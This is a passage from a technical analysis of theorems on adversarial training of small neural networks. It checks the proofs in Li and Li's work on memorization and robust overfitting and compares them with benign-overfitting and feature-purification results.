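Early in training, the signal grows almost entirely because of the clean term, which has weight $1-\lambda$ in the loss. Li and Li's simulation is an extreme case because $\delta=\alpha$, so the strongest attack on the signal patch removes it completely, and the attacked copies contribute no gradient along $w^*$. The simulation uses $\lambda=0.9$, so the network learns the feature from a clean term with weight $0.1$.

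The theorem leaves out purely adversarial training ($\lambda=1$), and Li and Li do not analyse it, but their formulas show what to expect. The growth constant falls from about $\tfrac32(1-\lambda)\eta\alpha^3$ to $\tfrac32\eta(\alpha-\delta)^3$. Apart from the factor $1-\lambda$, this is a reduction by

$$\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{\alpha}\Big)^3=0.01^3=10^{-6}$$

The signal would grow about a million times more slowly, and $T_0$ would rise from $0.1/\eta$ to $100{,}000/\eta$ steps. The early growth of the noise components does not depend on $\lambda$, because the attack does not change the noise patches. After about $40/\eta$ steps, the network would have memorized the attacked training inputs, while the leading signal component would still be within one percent of its random starting value. Without having learned the feature, the network would have no basis for classifying new inputs correctly,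 even clean ones. Clean generalization in this model therefore depends on the clean term, but a clean share of one percent is enough, since $T_0$ would then be about $10/\eta$, still earlier than memorization.

The slowdown comes from combining a purely adversarial loss with an attack radius that removes nearly all the signal. Lee and Chung train their network on attacked inputs alone and still obtain $T_0=\tilde\Theta(1/(\eta\alpha^3\sigma_0))$. An attack that leaves half the signal makes growth only eight times slower, which doesn't change the order of $T_0$.

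Rice and colleagues trained a network only on attacked images, and the final network still classified 86.6% of clean test images correctly. If the theorem's model describes such a network at all, that accuracy must come from features that the attack leaves largely intact, because a feature that it almost erased would have grown far too slowly.

### What the upper bound needs

Lemma 5.12 has to hold throughout training, which lasts at least a polynomial number of steps. In its proof, Li and Li bound the amount that the clean copies can add to $u$ in one step by

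$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\tilde O(\eta\alpha^2)}{1+\exp\big(\tilde\Omega(1)\big)}$$

They then sum this bound over all steps after $T_0$ and state that the total is $\tilde O(1/\alpha)$. But the bound is the same at every step, so the total is the bound times the number of steps. It stays below $1/\alpha$ only if the exponential is at least about $\eta\alpha^3T$, where $T$ is the length of training. The $\tilde\Omega(1)$ in the exponent stands for the clean margin, so the margin would have to be at least $\log(\eta\alpha^3T)$. The notation permits this because it can hide a power of $\log d$, but it also permits a margin of 1, in which case the total grows in proportion to $T$.

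Jelassi and Li state the requirement openly in a remark: they treat $\psi$ as small only when the margin exceeds roughly $\log T$. The margin is nowhere near that large at $T_0$, however. Let $z=\alpha^3u^3$ be the leading filter's contribution to the clean margin. Once $z$ is above 1 or so, $\psi(z)$ is close to $e^{-z}$, and the update rule without the attacked copies and the noise gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt}\approx 9(1-\lambda)\,\eta\,\alpha^2\,z^{4/3}\,e^{-z}$$

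Apart from logarithmic factors, $e^z$ grows in proportion to $\eta\alpha^2t$. Reaching a margin of $\log(\eta\alpha^3T)$ would take about $\alpha T$ steps, which is longer than training lasts.

The lemma still holds because, by the same equation, $z$ grows only like $\log(\eta\alpha^2t)$. So $u$ grows like the cube root of that logarithm, divided by $\alpha$, and remains $\tilde O(1/\alpha)$ after any polynomial number of steps. In the running example, with $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the clean copies would have raised $u$ to only about 0.29 after a billion steps, and memorized noise would slow this growth further.

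A correct proof therefore has to use the fact that the clean gradient keeps shrinking. Jelassi and Li do this in the corresponding lemma, bounding the gradient by a quantity that falls as $1/(t-T_0+1)$, so the terms add up to only about $\log T$. Their printed bound, of order $1/(\eta\alpha(t-T_0+1))$, is too large by a factor of $\alpha$ to give the final result, but the missing factor follows from the equation for $z$.

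Training must also not last too long, because $u$ keeps growing slowly and would eventually exceed any bound of the form $\tilde O(1/\alpha)$. Li and Li set only a minimum for $T$, whereas Jelassi and Li cap it at $d^{O(\log d)}/\eta$, which keeps $\log T$ within a power of $\log d$.

The second term of Lemma 5.12 limits how strong the signal can be. Li and Li show that the pushes from the attacked copies, averaged over the training inputs and summed over all steps, total at most $\tilde O(1/(\eta\sigma_0))$ for fixed $\lambda$. Substituting this bound into the lemma gives a term of order $(\alpha-\delta)^3/\sigma_0$, or about $\alpha^3/d$ in their parameter regime. This term is at most $1/\alpha$ only when $\alpha^4\le d$, up to logarithmic factors. Their assumptions allow much stronger signals, and the running example, with $\alpha=10$ and $d=10{,}000$, is exactly at the limit. However,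 the proof drops a factor of $u^2$, which is at most about $1/\alpha^2$. Keeping that factor relaxes the condition to $\alpha^2\le d$, which the running example easily satisfies.

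## From the learned weights to clean and robust error

Once the leading signal component has stalled near $1/\alpha$, the noise components go on growing until the network fits every attacked training input. Theorem 5.9, the main result of Li and Li, describes the weights at that point and the error rates they produce. Gradient descent runs for a number of steps polynomial in $d$. Then, with high probability over the training set and the initial weights,

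$$U=\Theta(\alpha^{-q}),\qquad V_i=\Theta(1)\ \text{ for every training input } i$$

and consequently

$$\text{clean test error}=o(1),\qquad \text{robust training error}=o(1),\qquad \text{robust test error}\ \ge\ \tfrac12-o(1)$$

The first line comes from following the training steps. The second comes from the margin formulas and some probability theory. Its published proof contains mistakes, but they do not change the conclusion.

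### Errors on training inputs

Under the restricted attack, training input $i$ has margin $(\alpha-\delta)^qU+V_i$. Both terms are positive, so the network classifies every training input correctly and its robust training error against this attacker is exactly zero.

Li and Li get their $o(1)$ from the training loss instead, which they show falls at least as fast as $\tilde O(1)/(\eta(t-T_1+1))$, where $T_1$ is the step by which the network has memorized the noise. A training input on which the attack still fools the network has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so it adds at least $\lambda\log 2/N$ to the training objective. Once the objective drops below that threshold, the attack no longer fools the network on any training input. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $N=50$ inputs, the threshold is about 0.007.

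This argument is hard to reconcile with $V_i=\Theta(1)$, because the loss can approach zero only if the margins keep growing, and a loss of $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$ requires a $V_i$ of order $\log d$. The lemmas behind the theorem bound $V_i$ only up to logarithmic factors, and the theorem's $\Theta(1)$ makes sense only if it also ignores those factors.

### Errors on new inputs

A new input has the same signal patch as a training input with its label, but fresh noise. Write $V_{\text{new}}$ for the amount that this noise adds to the margin:

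$$V_{\text{new}}=y\sum_{r=1}^{m}\ \sum_{j\ne \mathrm{signal}(X)}\langle w_r,X[j]\rangle^q$$

The noise is independent of the label. Whatever it contributes to the network's output therefore favours the correct label half the time and the wrong one half the time. The network makes a mistake when the noise favours the wrong label and outweighs the signal term, so

$$\text{clean test error}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{P}\big(|V_{\text{new}}|>\alpha^qU\big),\qquad \text{robust test error}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{P}\big(|V_{\text{new}}|>(\alpha-\delta)^qU\big)$$

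The second relation is an equality against the restricted attacker. The theorem requires $|V_{\text{new}}|$ to be almost always smaller than the clean signal term and larger than the attacked one.

In the running example these two terms are 1 and $10^{-6}$. Suppose that a single filter has memorized all 50 training inputs and responds to the noise patch of each with 1, in the direction of the correct label. This filter has a length of about 1.4 along the memorized patches. A fresh noise patch has a standard deviation of 0.05 in any given direction, so the filter's response to it is Gaussian with standard deviation

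$$0.05\times1.41\approx0.07=\sqrt{N/d}$$

The cube of 0.07 is about $3.5\times10^{-4}$, which lies far below the clean signal term and far above the attacked one.

For one filter the error rates even have a closed form. Let $\rho=1-\delta/\alpha$ be the remaining signal fraction, so that the signal term is $\rho^3$. If $g$ is the filter's response to the new noise, counted as positive when it favours the correct label, then $g^3<-\rho^3$ exactly when $g<-\rho$. The network therefore misclassifies a share

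$$\Phi\big(-\rho\sqrt{d/N}\big)$$

of new inputs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The table applies the formula to the same trained network under attacks of different strengths.

| Signal left by the attack | Share of new inputs misclassified |
|---|---|
| 100% (no attack) | about $10^{-45}$ |
| 50% | below $10^{-12}$ |
| 10% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 1% (running example) | 44.4% |
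| 0% | 50% |

This network would be almost perfectly robust to a restricted attack that halves the signal, and it fails only when the attack removes nearly all of the signal.

At a remaining fraction of 1%, the error is 44%, still below the 50% of random guessing, although the typical noise term is about 350 times the attacked signal term. That ratio is so large because the responses are cubed. Before cubing, the noise response is 0.07 and the signal response is 0.01, a factor of seven apart, and a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.07 falls between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ about 11% of the time.

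The one-filter calculation also leaves out some noise. Gradient steps move a filter only along $w^*$ and the training inputs' noise patches, which together span at most 51 of the 10,000 dimensions. The random initial weights never change in the other dimensions. This unchanged part of each of the 50 filters has length about 1, so each filter has a response of about 0.05 to any new noise patch. Summing the cubes of these responses gives $V_{\text{new}}$ a standard deviation of about 0.004. This is still tiny compared with the clean signal term of 1, but it brings the error under attack to about 49.99%.

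The leftover weights matter even more if different filters memorize different inputs. This is likelier because a filter's initial responses to different noise patches are almost independent, so the filter that starts with the strongest response to one input will usually have no such advantage on the next. A filter that has memorized a single input needs a length of only 0.2 along that input's noise patch, much less than its leftover length of 1. The standard deviation of $V_{\text{new}}$ is again about 0.004, nearly all of it from weights that training did not change. In this version of the example, memorization causes the robust failure mainly by stopping the growth of the signal component, and the noise that then determines the label of an attacked input was already present at initialization.

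An attacker who may change any patch can cause errors on far more than half of new inputs. In the one-filter case, suppose the attacker shortens the signal patch by 9.8 instead of 9.9. The signal term is still only $8\times10^{-6}$, and a perturbation of length $\sqrt{9.9^2-9.8^2}\approx1.4$ remains for the noise patch. Moving the noise patch that far against the filter lowers the response by about 2, which makes the margin negative for almost every new input. The same perturbation also causes errors on memorized training inputs, so the theorem separates training inputs from new ones only under the restricted attack.

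### The tail of a cubed Gaussian

To bound the clean test error in general, Li and Li split each filter into a part along $w^*$ and a part $\beta_r$ orthogonal to it, and take the length of every $\beta_r$ to be $\Theta(1)$. They then treat $V_{\text{new}}$ as sub-Gaussian, which means that its large values are at least as rare as those of some Gaussian variable. This gives

$$\text{clean test error}\ \le\ \exp\left(-\frac{\tilde\Omega(1)}{\sigma^6\sum_r\|\beta_r\|^6}\right)$$

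But $V_{\text{new}}$ is a sum of cubed Gaussians, and a cubed Gaussian is not sub-Gaussian. If a Gaussian $X$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $X^3$ exceeds $s$ when $X$ exceeds $s^{1/3}$, so the probability that $X^3$ exceeds $s$ falls roughly like $\exp(-s^{2/3}/2\sigma^2)$. A sub-Gaussian tail would have $s^2$ in the exponent.

The claim goes back to a lemma of Jelassi and Li, whose proof expands $\mathbb{E}[e^{tX^3}]$ as a power series. The series involves the Gaussian moments $\mathbb{E}[X^{6k}]=(6k-1)!!\,\sigma^{6k}$, where $n!!$ is the product of the odd numbers up to $n$, but the proof uses $(2k-1)!!$ in place of $(6k-1)!!$. For $k=1$, this gives $X^3$ a variance of $\sigma^6$ instead of $15\sigma^6$. With the correct moments, the series diverges because $e^{tx^3}$ grows faster than the Gaussian density shrinks.

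Jelassi and Li make a second mistake in the next lemma. They treat the filters' contributions as independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. But all the filters act on the same noise patches, so their contributions can be strongly correlated. If all $m$ filters were identical, the standard deviation of the sum would be $\sqrt m$ times what this rule gives.

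In the one-filter example, the sub-Gaussian formula puts the chance of a noise term larger than 1 at about $e^{-4{,}000{,}000}$. The true order of magnitude is $e^{-100}$. Both are negligible, and the conclusion survives in general as well. *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures* (2025) includes a tail bound for polynomials of independent Gaussians that needs no independence between filters. For a cubic with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$ it reads

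$$\mathbb{P}\big(|V_{\text{new}}|\ge s\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\left(-\frac{(s/\tau)^{2/3}}{2\sqrt2\,e}\right)$$

With one filter, $\tau=\sqrt{15}\times3.5\times10^{-4}\approx0.0014$, and the bound at $s=1$ is about $5\times10^{-5}$. This is much looser than the exact value of $10^{-45}$, but it holds however the filters share the memorized noise. If $\tau$ shrinks like any power of $1/d$, the bound falls faster than any power of $1/d$, so replacing the faulty lemma changes the rate but not the result.

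Neither version works unless $\tau$ shrinks, and the stated assumptions do not guarantee that because they allow $N$ to be any power of $d$. If one filter memorizes everything, $\tau$ is of order $(N/d)^{3/2}$, which is small only when $N$ is much smaller than $d$. The leftover initial weights contribute a term of order $\sigma^3\sqrt N$ regardless of how the filters share the memorization. For example, the assumptions permit $N=d$, $\sigma=d^{-0.1}$ and $\alpha=d^{0.5}$. The leftover weights alone then give new inputs a noise term of order $d^{0.2}$, which is much larger than the clean signal term of order 1. The theorem needs an explicit upper limit on the number of training inputs. The running example, with 50 inputs in 10,000 dimensions, is well within any such limit.

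### How often the noise is too small to matter

The bound on robust test error needs the opposite kind of estimate. The noise term must rarely be as small as the attacked signal term, $\kappa=(\alpha-\delta)^3U$, because otherwise the weak signal would decide the label and get it right. Mathematicians call such a result an anti-concentration inequality. The standard one for polynomials is the Carbery–Wright theorem, which appears in *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025) in a form that covers Gaussian noise. Applied to a cubic with standard deviation $\tau$, it gives

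$$\mathbb{P}\big(|V_{\text{new}}|\le\kappa\big)\ \lesssim\ 3\left(\frac{\kappa}{\tau}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The cube root is the same effect that held the one-filter error at 44%.

We still need to show that $\tau$ is much larger than $\kappa$, and memorization ensures this. The filters' cubed responses to a training input's noise patch, which has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, add up to about 1. A fresh noise patch extends only about $1/\sqrt d$ times as far in the training patch's direction, so that direction contributes about $d^{-3/2}$ to the new noise term. Jelassi and Li expand a sum of this kind in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a Gaussian distribution, and the expansion shows that the remaining terms cannot cancel this contribution.

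The $N$ memorized patches are nearly orthogonal, so their contributions are nearly uncorrelated and together make $\tau$ at least of order $\sqrt N\,d^{-3/2}$. The leftover initial weights only increase $\tau$. The attacked signal term is at most of order $d^{-3/2}$, so up to logarithmic factors, the ratio $\kappa/\tau$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the probability that the signal determines the label is at most of order $N^{-1/6}$. This probability goes to zero as the training set grows, so the robust test error is at least $\tfrac12-o(1)$, as stated in the theorem.

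Li and Li quote a ready-made lemma from Jelassi and Li for this type of estimate, but in the quoted form it is too weak. It guarantees a noise term of at least order $\sigma^3$ with probability

$$1-\frac{O(d)}{2^{1/d}}$$

The $d$ in this expression is the degree of the polynomial, which is 3, not the patch dimension, so the subtracted term is a constant. If $d$ were the dimension, the term would grow without limit and the lemma would be vacuous. The constant appears because Jelassi and Li set a free parameter $\varepsilon$ to ½ in the last line of their proof. The previous line shows that a noise term is smaller than $\varepsilon\sigma^3$ with probability at most $O(3)\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$, and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink in that bound gives the estimate that the theorem needs.

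### The simulation

Li and Li also trained the two-layer network on artificial data generated exactly as in their model. They used these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Patch dimension $d$ | 100 |
| Patches per input $P$ | 2 |
| Signal strength $\alpha$ | 10 |
| Noise scale $\sigma$ | 1 |
| Standard deviation of initial weights $\sigma_0$ | 0.01 |
| Activation power $q$ | 3 |
| Training inputs $N$ | 20 |
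| Filters $m$ | 10 |
| Perturbation radius $\delta$ ($\ell_2$) | 10 |
| Share of attacked inputs in the loss $\lambda$ | 0.9 |
| Step size $\eta$ | 0.1 |
| Training steps $T$ | 100 |

The final network classified every training input correctly, both clean and under attack. On new inputs, its accuracy was 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% with one. Li and Li also plotted $U$ and the smallest, average and largest $V_i$ during training. The curves show that the network first learned part of the true feature and then memorized the noise in all 20 training inputs.

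With $\rho=1$ and $d/N=5$, the one-filter formula predicts a clean error of $\Phi(-\sqrt5)\approx1.3\%$, close to the measured 1.5%. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the formula assumes that one filter does all the memorizing and that the signal and the memorized noise contribute equally to the margin.

Li and Li describe the values as feasible under their assumptions, but two of them are at the boundary of what those assumptions allow. The noise patches are about as long as the signal, whereas the theorem requires the signal to be longer. If anything, this makes the clean accuracy more impressive.

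The second boundary value, $\delta=\alpha$, is more serious because it lets the attack erase the signal patch, the only part of the input that depends on the label. No classifier could then get more than half of the attacked new inputs right. Unlike the theorem's setting, the simulation therefore had no robust solution, and memorizing noise was the only way to fit the attacked training inputs. A radius of 9 would have been a better test. It leaves a tenth of the signal ($1/\sqrt d$ for $d=100$), so a network that relied on the true feature could resist the restricted attack. The one-filter formula predicts that a memorizing network would misclassify about 41% of new inputs under this attack.

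Erasing only the signal would leave an accuracy of about 50%, but the measured robust accuracy is 17.5%. The difference probably arises because Li and Li measured it with standard PGD, which, unlike the training attack, can also push the noise patch towards the wrong label.

That makes the perfect robust accuracy on training inputs surprising. With 20 inputs and 10 filters, each filter memorizes two inputs on average. If a filter's response to both is 1, its length along their patches is about $\sqrt2/10\approx0.14$. An attacker can take a training input memorized by one filter and move its noise patch 8 units against another filter. The second filter's response becomes about $-1.1$, which adds $-1.4$ to the margin. The attacker still has 6 units for the signal patch, enough to cut a signal term of 1 to 0.06. The margin is then about $1+0.06-1.4\approx-0.4$, so the network misclassifies the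 input.

PGD may have missed such attacks because of the activation. The gradient of $z^3$ is $3z^2$, which almost vanishes where a filter's response is near zero, so PGD has little gradient to follow toward pushing against the second filter, even though doing so would help. The reported 100% is thus an upper bound on the true robust training accuracy, which may be much lower.

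## Proofs that adversarial training can generalize robustly

In Li and Li's Theorem 5.9, adversarial training ends in memorization and high robust test error. In other theorems about similar networks, it ends with low robust test error. The assumptions of these theorems differ from those of Theorem 5.9 in several ways, mainly in how much of the signal remains after the attack.

### Removing the fragile part of a feature

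*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), the oldest of these results and three years earlier than Li and Li's, proved that clean training can leave a two-layer network vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations and that adversarial training can then make it robust to them.

Their data follow a sparse coding model. An input is $x=\mathbf{M}z+\xi$, where the columns $\mathbf{M}_1,\dots,\mathbf{M}_d$ are orthogonal features, $z$ lists how much of each feature the input contains, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, with sizes between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries, with weights $w^*_j$ of similar size.

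After clean training, many neurons have weights of the form

$$w_i\ \propto\ \mathbf{M}_j+\Theta\Big(\frac kd\Big)\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}\mathbf{M}_{j'}$$

The first term is a single feature. The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a tiny amount of every other feature. Gradient descent builds up the mixture because the mixture's direction always correlates slightly with the label. A clean input contains few features, so the mixture hardly affects the response to it. But a perturbation in the mixture's direction changes the response about $\sqrt d$ times as much as a clean input of the same length would.

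Adversarial training starts from the clean-trained network and removes the mixtures, which changes the weights very little. For some small constant $c$, the robust test error falls to $o(1)$ against every perturbation of $\ell_2$ length up to $k^{-(0.5+c)}$. At this radius, the clean-trained network fails on almost every input, even if it was trained on unlimited data.

The radius is just below $1/\sqrt k$, the strength of the weakest feature present in an input. A neuron with a threshold of about half that strength can therefore ignore the small changes that an attacker spreads over many features, whereas a linear classifier adds them all up. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that no polynomial of constant degree can be robust on such data. Li and Li's network is cubic, so it could not be robust on this data however it was trained.

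The proof assumes a very large training set and a penalty on large weights, and it does not involve memorization. It also relies on training the network on clean data before adversarial training begins, although Allen-Zhu and Li report that this works no worse in practice than starting adversarial training from random weights.

### A stronger feature to learn

Li and Li's companion paper, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, gives each class a robust feature that is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature that appears in many patches but has a norm of only about $\sigma\sqrt d$, the same as the noise in a patch. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation radius is of the same order, so an attack can erase the non-robust feature but removes only a small share of the robust one.

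Standard training on these data learns mainly the non-robust feature and ends with a robust test error of $1-o(1)$. Adversarial training ends with a robust test error of $o(1)$ against every perturbation within the radius.

The reason is that the two features grow at different rates. With a cubic activation, a feature's early growth rate is proportional to the sum of its cubed strengths over the patches. In the paper's simulation, one patch has the robust feature at strength 2 and fifteen have the non-robust feature at strength 1. The sum is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust feature, so the non-robust feature grows faster.

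The training attack takes one gradient step and clips it to the radius. While the network's responses are small, this step is small, and training resembles standard training. As the responses to the non-robust feature grow, the attack on it strengthens until it cancels the feature and those responses stop growing. The responses to the robust feature keep growing. With the simulation's radius of 1.2, an attack leaves at least 0.8 of the robust feature's strength, which still contributes $0.8^3\approx0.5$ to the sum. The switch came after about 150 training steps, and until then the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

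The same power of the remaining signal fraction that stalls $w^*$ in Theorem 5.9 also stops the non-robust feature. The companion paper adds a feature that survives the attack, and it also lets the training attacker change every patch. Each noise coordinate has size about $\sigma$ and the attacker can change it by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so memorizing the noise would do little to protect a training input.

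### Fitting wrong labels without losing robustness

A network can also memorize its training set and remain robust. In benign overfitting, a network fits its training set completely, including any wrong labels, yet does nearly as well on new inputs as any classifier could. If a random share $p$ of all labels is wrong, no classifier can have an error below $p$.

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, proved that benign overfitting can happen under attack. Each input in their data is the sum of signal and noise, $x=y\alpha w^*+\xi$, and the noise has a standard deviation of order 1 in every direction, including along $w^*$. The attacker can change the whole input within an $\ell_2$ radius $\delta\le\alpha$. The network has two layers with ReLU or similar activations.

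The theorem requires $d$ to be at least a large constant $C$ times both $N\alpha^2$ and, up to further factors, $N^2$. It also requires a signal strong enough for clean generalization. Training then brings the robust training error to zero and the clean test error close to $p$. For robust test error there is one more condition:

$$\frac{\delta}{\alpha}\ \le\ \frac1C\sqrt{\frac{N\alpha^2}{d}}$$

Under it, the robust test error is at most

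$$p+2\exp\left(-c\,\alpha^2\Big(\frac1C\sqrt{\frac{N\alpha^2}{d}}-\frac{\delta}{\alpha}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $c$ depends on the noise distribution. The condition is easier to read in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{SNR}=\alpha/(\sigma\sqrt d)$. With $\sigma=1$, the square root equals $\sqrt N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$.

A single linear filter shows where this quantity comes from. The first training step, in which Wang and colleagues leave the inputs unperturbed, moves the filter along

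$$\sum_i y_ix_i\approx N\alpha\,w^*+\sum_i y_i\xi_i$$

when the labels are correct. The signal part has length $N\alpha$. The noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so together they have length about $\sigma\sqrt{Nd}$. On a new input, the filter's average margin is $N\alpha^2$, and an attack of length $\delta$ can lower it by $\delta$ times the filter's length. The average margin stays positive if

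$$\frac\delta\alpha<\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},\qquad s=\sqrt N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$$

For small $s$ this is the condition in the theorem, up to the constant. Later steps roughly preserve the direction, because the strongest attack on a linear filter pushes each input directly against that filter.

On the training inputs, the filter has an extra margin of about $\sigma^2d$ from memorized noise. A mislabelled input has a margin of about $\sigma^2d-N\alpha^2$, so the filter can fit it only if $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is below 1. This is why the theorem needs $d$ to be much larger than $N\alpha^2$.

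With $N=100$, $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\alpha=40$ and $\sigma=1$, we get $s=0.4$. On a training input, the signal contributes 160,000 to the margin and the memorized noise contributes 1,000,000. Even so, an attack a quarter as long as the signal fools the filter on fewer than one new input in a million. An attack half as long as the signal fools it on nearly all new inputs, though the training inputs could withstand attacks more than twice as long as the signal. A filter along $w^*$ alone would be almost perfectly robust against attacks half as long as the signal on new inputs.

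The same data and filter can thus show benign overfitting at one radius and CGRO at another. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows for both, because its guarantees on robust training error and clean test error hold for every radius up to $\alpha$, but its guarantee on robust test error holds only up to a much smaller radius.

Wang and colleagues trained on 100 inputs with 10% wrong labels. The robust training loss fell to zero and the robust test error approached 10%. The dimension never exceeded 18,000, but the theorem requires at least $N^2=10{,}000$ times a large constant and a logarithm. Benign overfitting therefore also occurs outside the range that the proof covers.

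### The same effect in a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to weight each patch's contribution to the output. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified vision transformer with a single attention layer and a fixed linear output. Their data resemble Li and Li's, with one signal patch and noise patches orthogonal to the signal. But the two classes have orthogonal signal vectors of length $\alpha$, and the attacker may move every patch by up to $\delta$.

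The theorem has two cases:

- If $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least a constant and $\delta$ is at most of order $\alpha/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the width of the attention layer, attention learns much as it does in clean training.
- If $\delta$ is larger, up to order $\alpha$, attention stays nearly uniform and the network behaves like a linear model. To reach a robust training loss of $\epsilon$, it needs $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ of order $1/\epsilon$ and more training steps.

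In both cases the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac\delta\alpha\Big)^2\right)=\exp\left(-C\Big(\frac{\alpha-\delta}{\sigma}\Big)^2\right)$$

Robustness must end at a smaller radius than the bound implies. Read literally, the bound gives robustness almost up to $\delta=\alpha$, but the two signal vectors are $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ apart, so an attacker with a radius of $0.71\alpha$ can move both to the midpoint between them. Nothing in the input then reveals the label, and no classifier can have a robust test error below 50%. Zhang and colleagues call their range of radii almost tight, and they prove that every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25% from $\delta=\alpha$ on.

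Uniform attention lowers the limit further. The attacker can push all $M$ patches in the same harmful direction, while only one patch carries the signal, so a linear model fails once $\delta$ exceeds about $\alpha/(\sqrt2M)$. With the 16 patches used in the synthetic experiments, this limit is 4.4% of the signal's length. The second case can therefore hold only when $\delta$ is a small fraction of $\alpha$.

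This is also benign overfitting in a weaker sense than Wang and colleagues', because the data contain no wrong labels. Wang and colleagues need $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be small so that the network can fit wrong labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues need it to be large so that the signal dominates. In synthetic experiments with 2 to 22 training inputs, Zhang and colleagues found high robust accuracy only where $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeded a roughly constant threshold.

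### The theorems side by side

| Result | Data | Network | Training attacker | Radius relative to signal | Noise fitted? | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Sparse mixtures of features | Two-layer ReLU, first trained on clean data | Changes the whole input | Just below the weakest feature present | No | $o(1)$ |
| *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* | A robust and a non-robust feature per class | Two-layer smoothed ReLU | One gradient step, every patch | Far below the robust feature | Not stated | $o(1)$ |
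| Wang and colleagues | Signal plus noise in one vector, share $p$ of labels wrong | Two-layer ReLU or similar | Changes the whole input | At most $\frac1C\sqrt N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}$ | Yes, including wrong labels | Close to $p$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | One signal patch, noise patches | One attention layer, linear output | Changes every patch | At most a small constant | Loss near zero, no wrong labels | Near zero |
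| Li and Li | One signal patch, noise patches | Two-layer cubic | Changes the signal patch only | $1-\dfrac{1}{\sqrt d\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}$ | Yes, in every input | At least $\tfrac12-o(1)$ |

### How much signal the attack must leave

In Li and Li's model, memorization is harmless under attacks on the signal patch as long as the signal term $(\alpha-\delta)^3U$ is much larger than the noise term $V_{\text{new}}$. For a single memorizing filter, this requires the attack to leave a fraction of the signal well above $\sqrt{N/d}$. In the running example, $\sqrt{N/d}$ is 0.07 and the attack leaves 0.01, so the condition is not met.

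That comparison holds the trained network fixed, but the radius also affects what the network learns. Once the clean copies have raised the leading signal component to 0.1, the remaining growth must come from the attacked copies. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the update rule gives the number of further steps needed for the feature alone to produce a margin of 1 on attacked inputs. Memorizing the noise takes on the order of $40/\eta$ steps, or closer to $10/\eta$ for filters that initially respond unusually strongly to it.

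| Signal left by the attack | Steps to fit attacked inputs through the feature | What happens first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.05/\eta$ | Feature learning |
| 20% | $1.3/\eta$ | Feature learning |
| 10% | $12/\eta$ | Too close to call |
| 5% | $100/\eta$ | Memorization |
| 1% (running example) | $13{,}000/\eta$ | Memorization |

If the network learns the feature first, the attacked inputs soon have large margins, and little gradient remains to drive memorization. Lee and Chung prove such a result for a cubic network, assuming the same restricted training attacker, a radius that does not erase the signal, and no unlearnable samples, which are training inputs whose feature the network cannot represent. Under these assumptions, the noise responses stay at their initial scale, and the robust test error is $o(1)$. More training inputs also help, because the time needed to memorize them grows in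 proportion to $N$.

Memorization does harm at much smaller perturbation sizes when the attacker can change the noise patch of a new input. In the running example, the memorizing filter has a length of about 1.4, so moving that patch 0.7 units against it, or 7% of the signal's length, cancels the entire clean signal term. A filter with the same signal component and no memorized noise would withstand perturbations about ten times as large. Memorized noise is harmless against such an attacker only if the filter's length times the radius stays below its response to the signal, as Wang and colleagues' radius condition ensures.

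### What the assumptions leave uncompared

The theorems also differ in data, network and attacker, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the radius. Only Li and Li allow a radius that nearly erases the signal while a robust solution still exists. They do this by keeping the noise orthogonal to $w^*$ and restricting the attacker. In Wang and colleagues' data, the noise also has a component along the signal, so as $\delta$ approaches $\alpha$ the attacked classes overlap and even the best classifier fails.

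We also do not know what Li and Li's network would learn if the training attacker could change the noise patches. Memorized noise would then protect the training inputs less, so the robust training error might stay high, or the network might learn more of the true feature. The companion paper allows such an attacker, but its data model also includes a feature that the attack cannot erase.

The papers also differ in their training objectives. Li and Li mix clean and attacked inputs, Allen-Zhu and Li train on clean inputs first, and the other three papers in the table train on attacked inputs alone. Attacks of intermediate radius remain largely unexplored. Wang and colleagues leave them to future work, and Li and Li's proof covers only attacks strong enough to remove almost all of the signal.

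## Evidence of local memorization in image classifiers

The theorems so far concern artificial data. Nobody can say exactly which pixels of a real photograph are signal and which are noise, so nobody can compute $U$ or $V_i$ for a network trained on photographs. Researchers can still ask whether such a network resists attack on a training image only because it trained on that image. If so, it has memorized the image, whatever the mechanism. The memorization is local if it affects the network's output only within about one perturbation radius of that image.

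### A ball around each training image

The classifier that Li and Li constructed to show how few parameters CGRO needs departs from the easily attacked $f_{\text{clean}}$ only in a ball around each training input, so its memorization is purely local. With $B_i$ for the ball around training input $X_i$, it is

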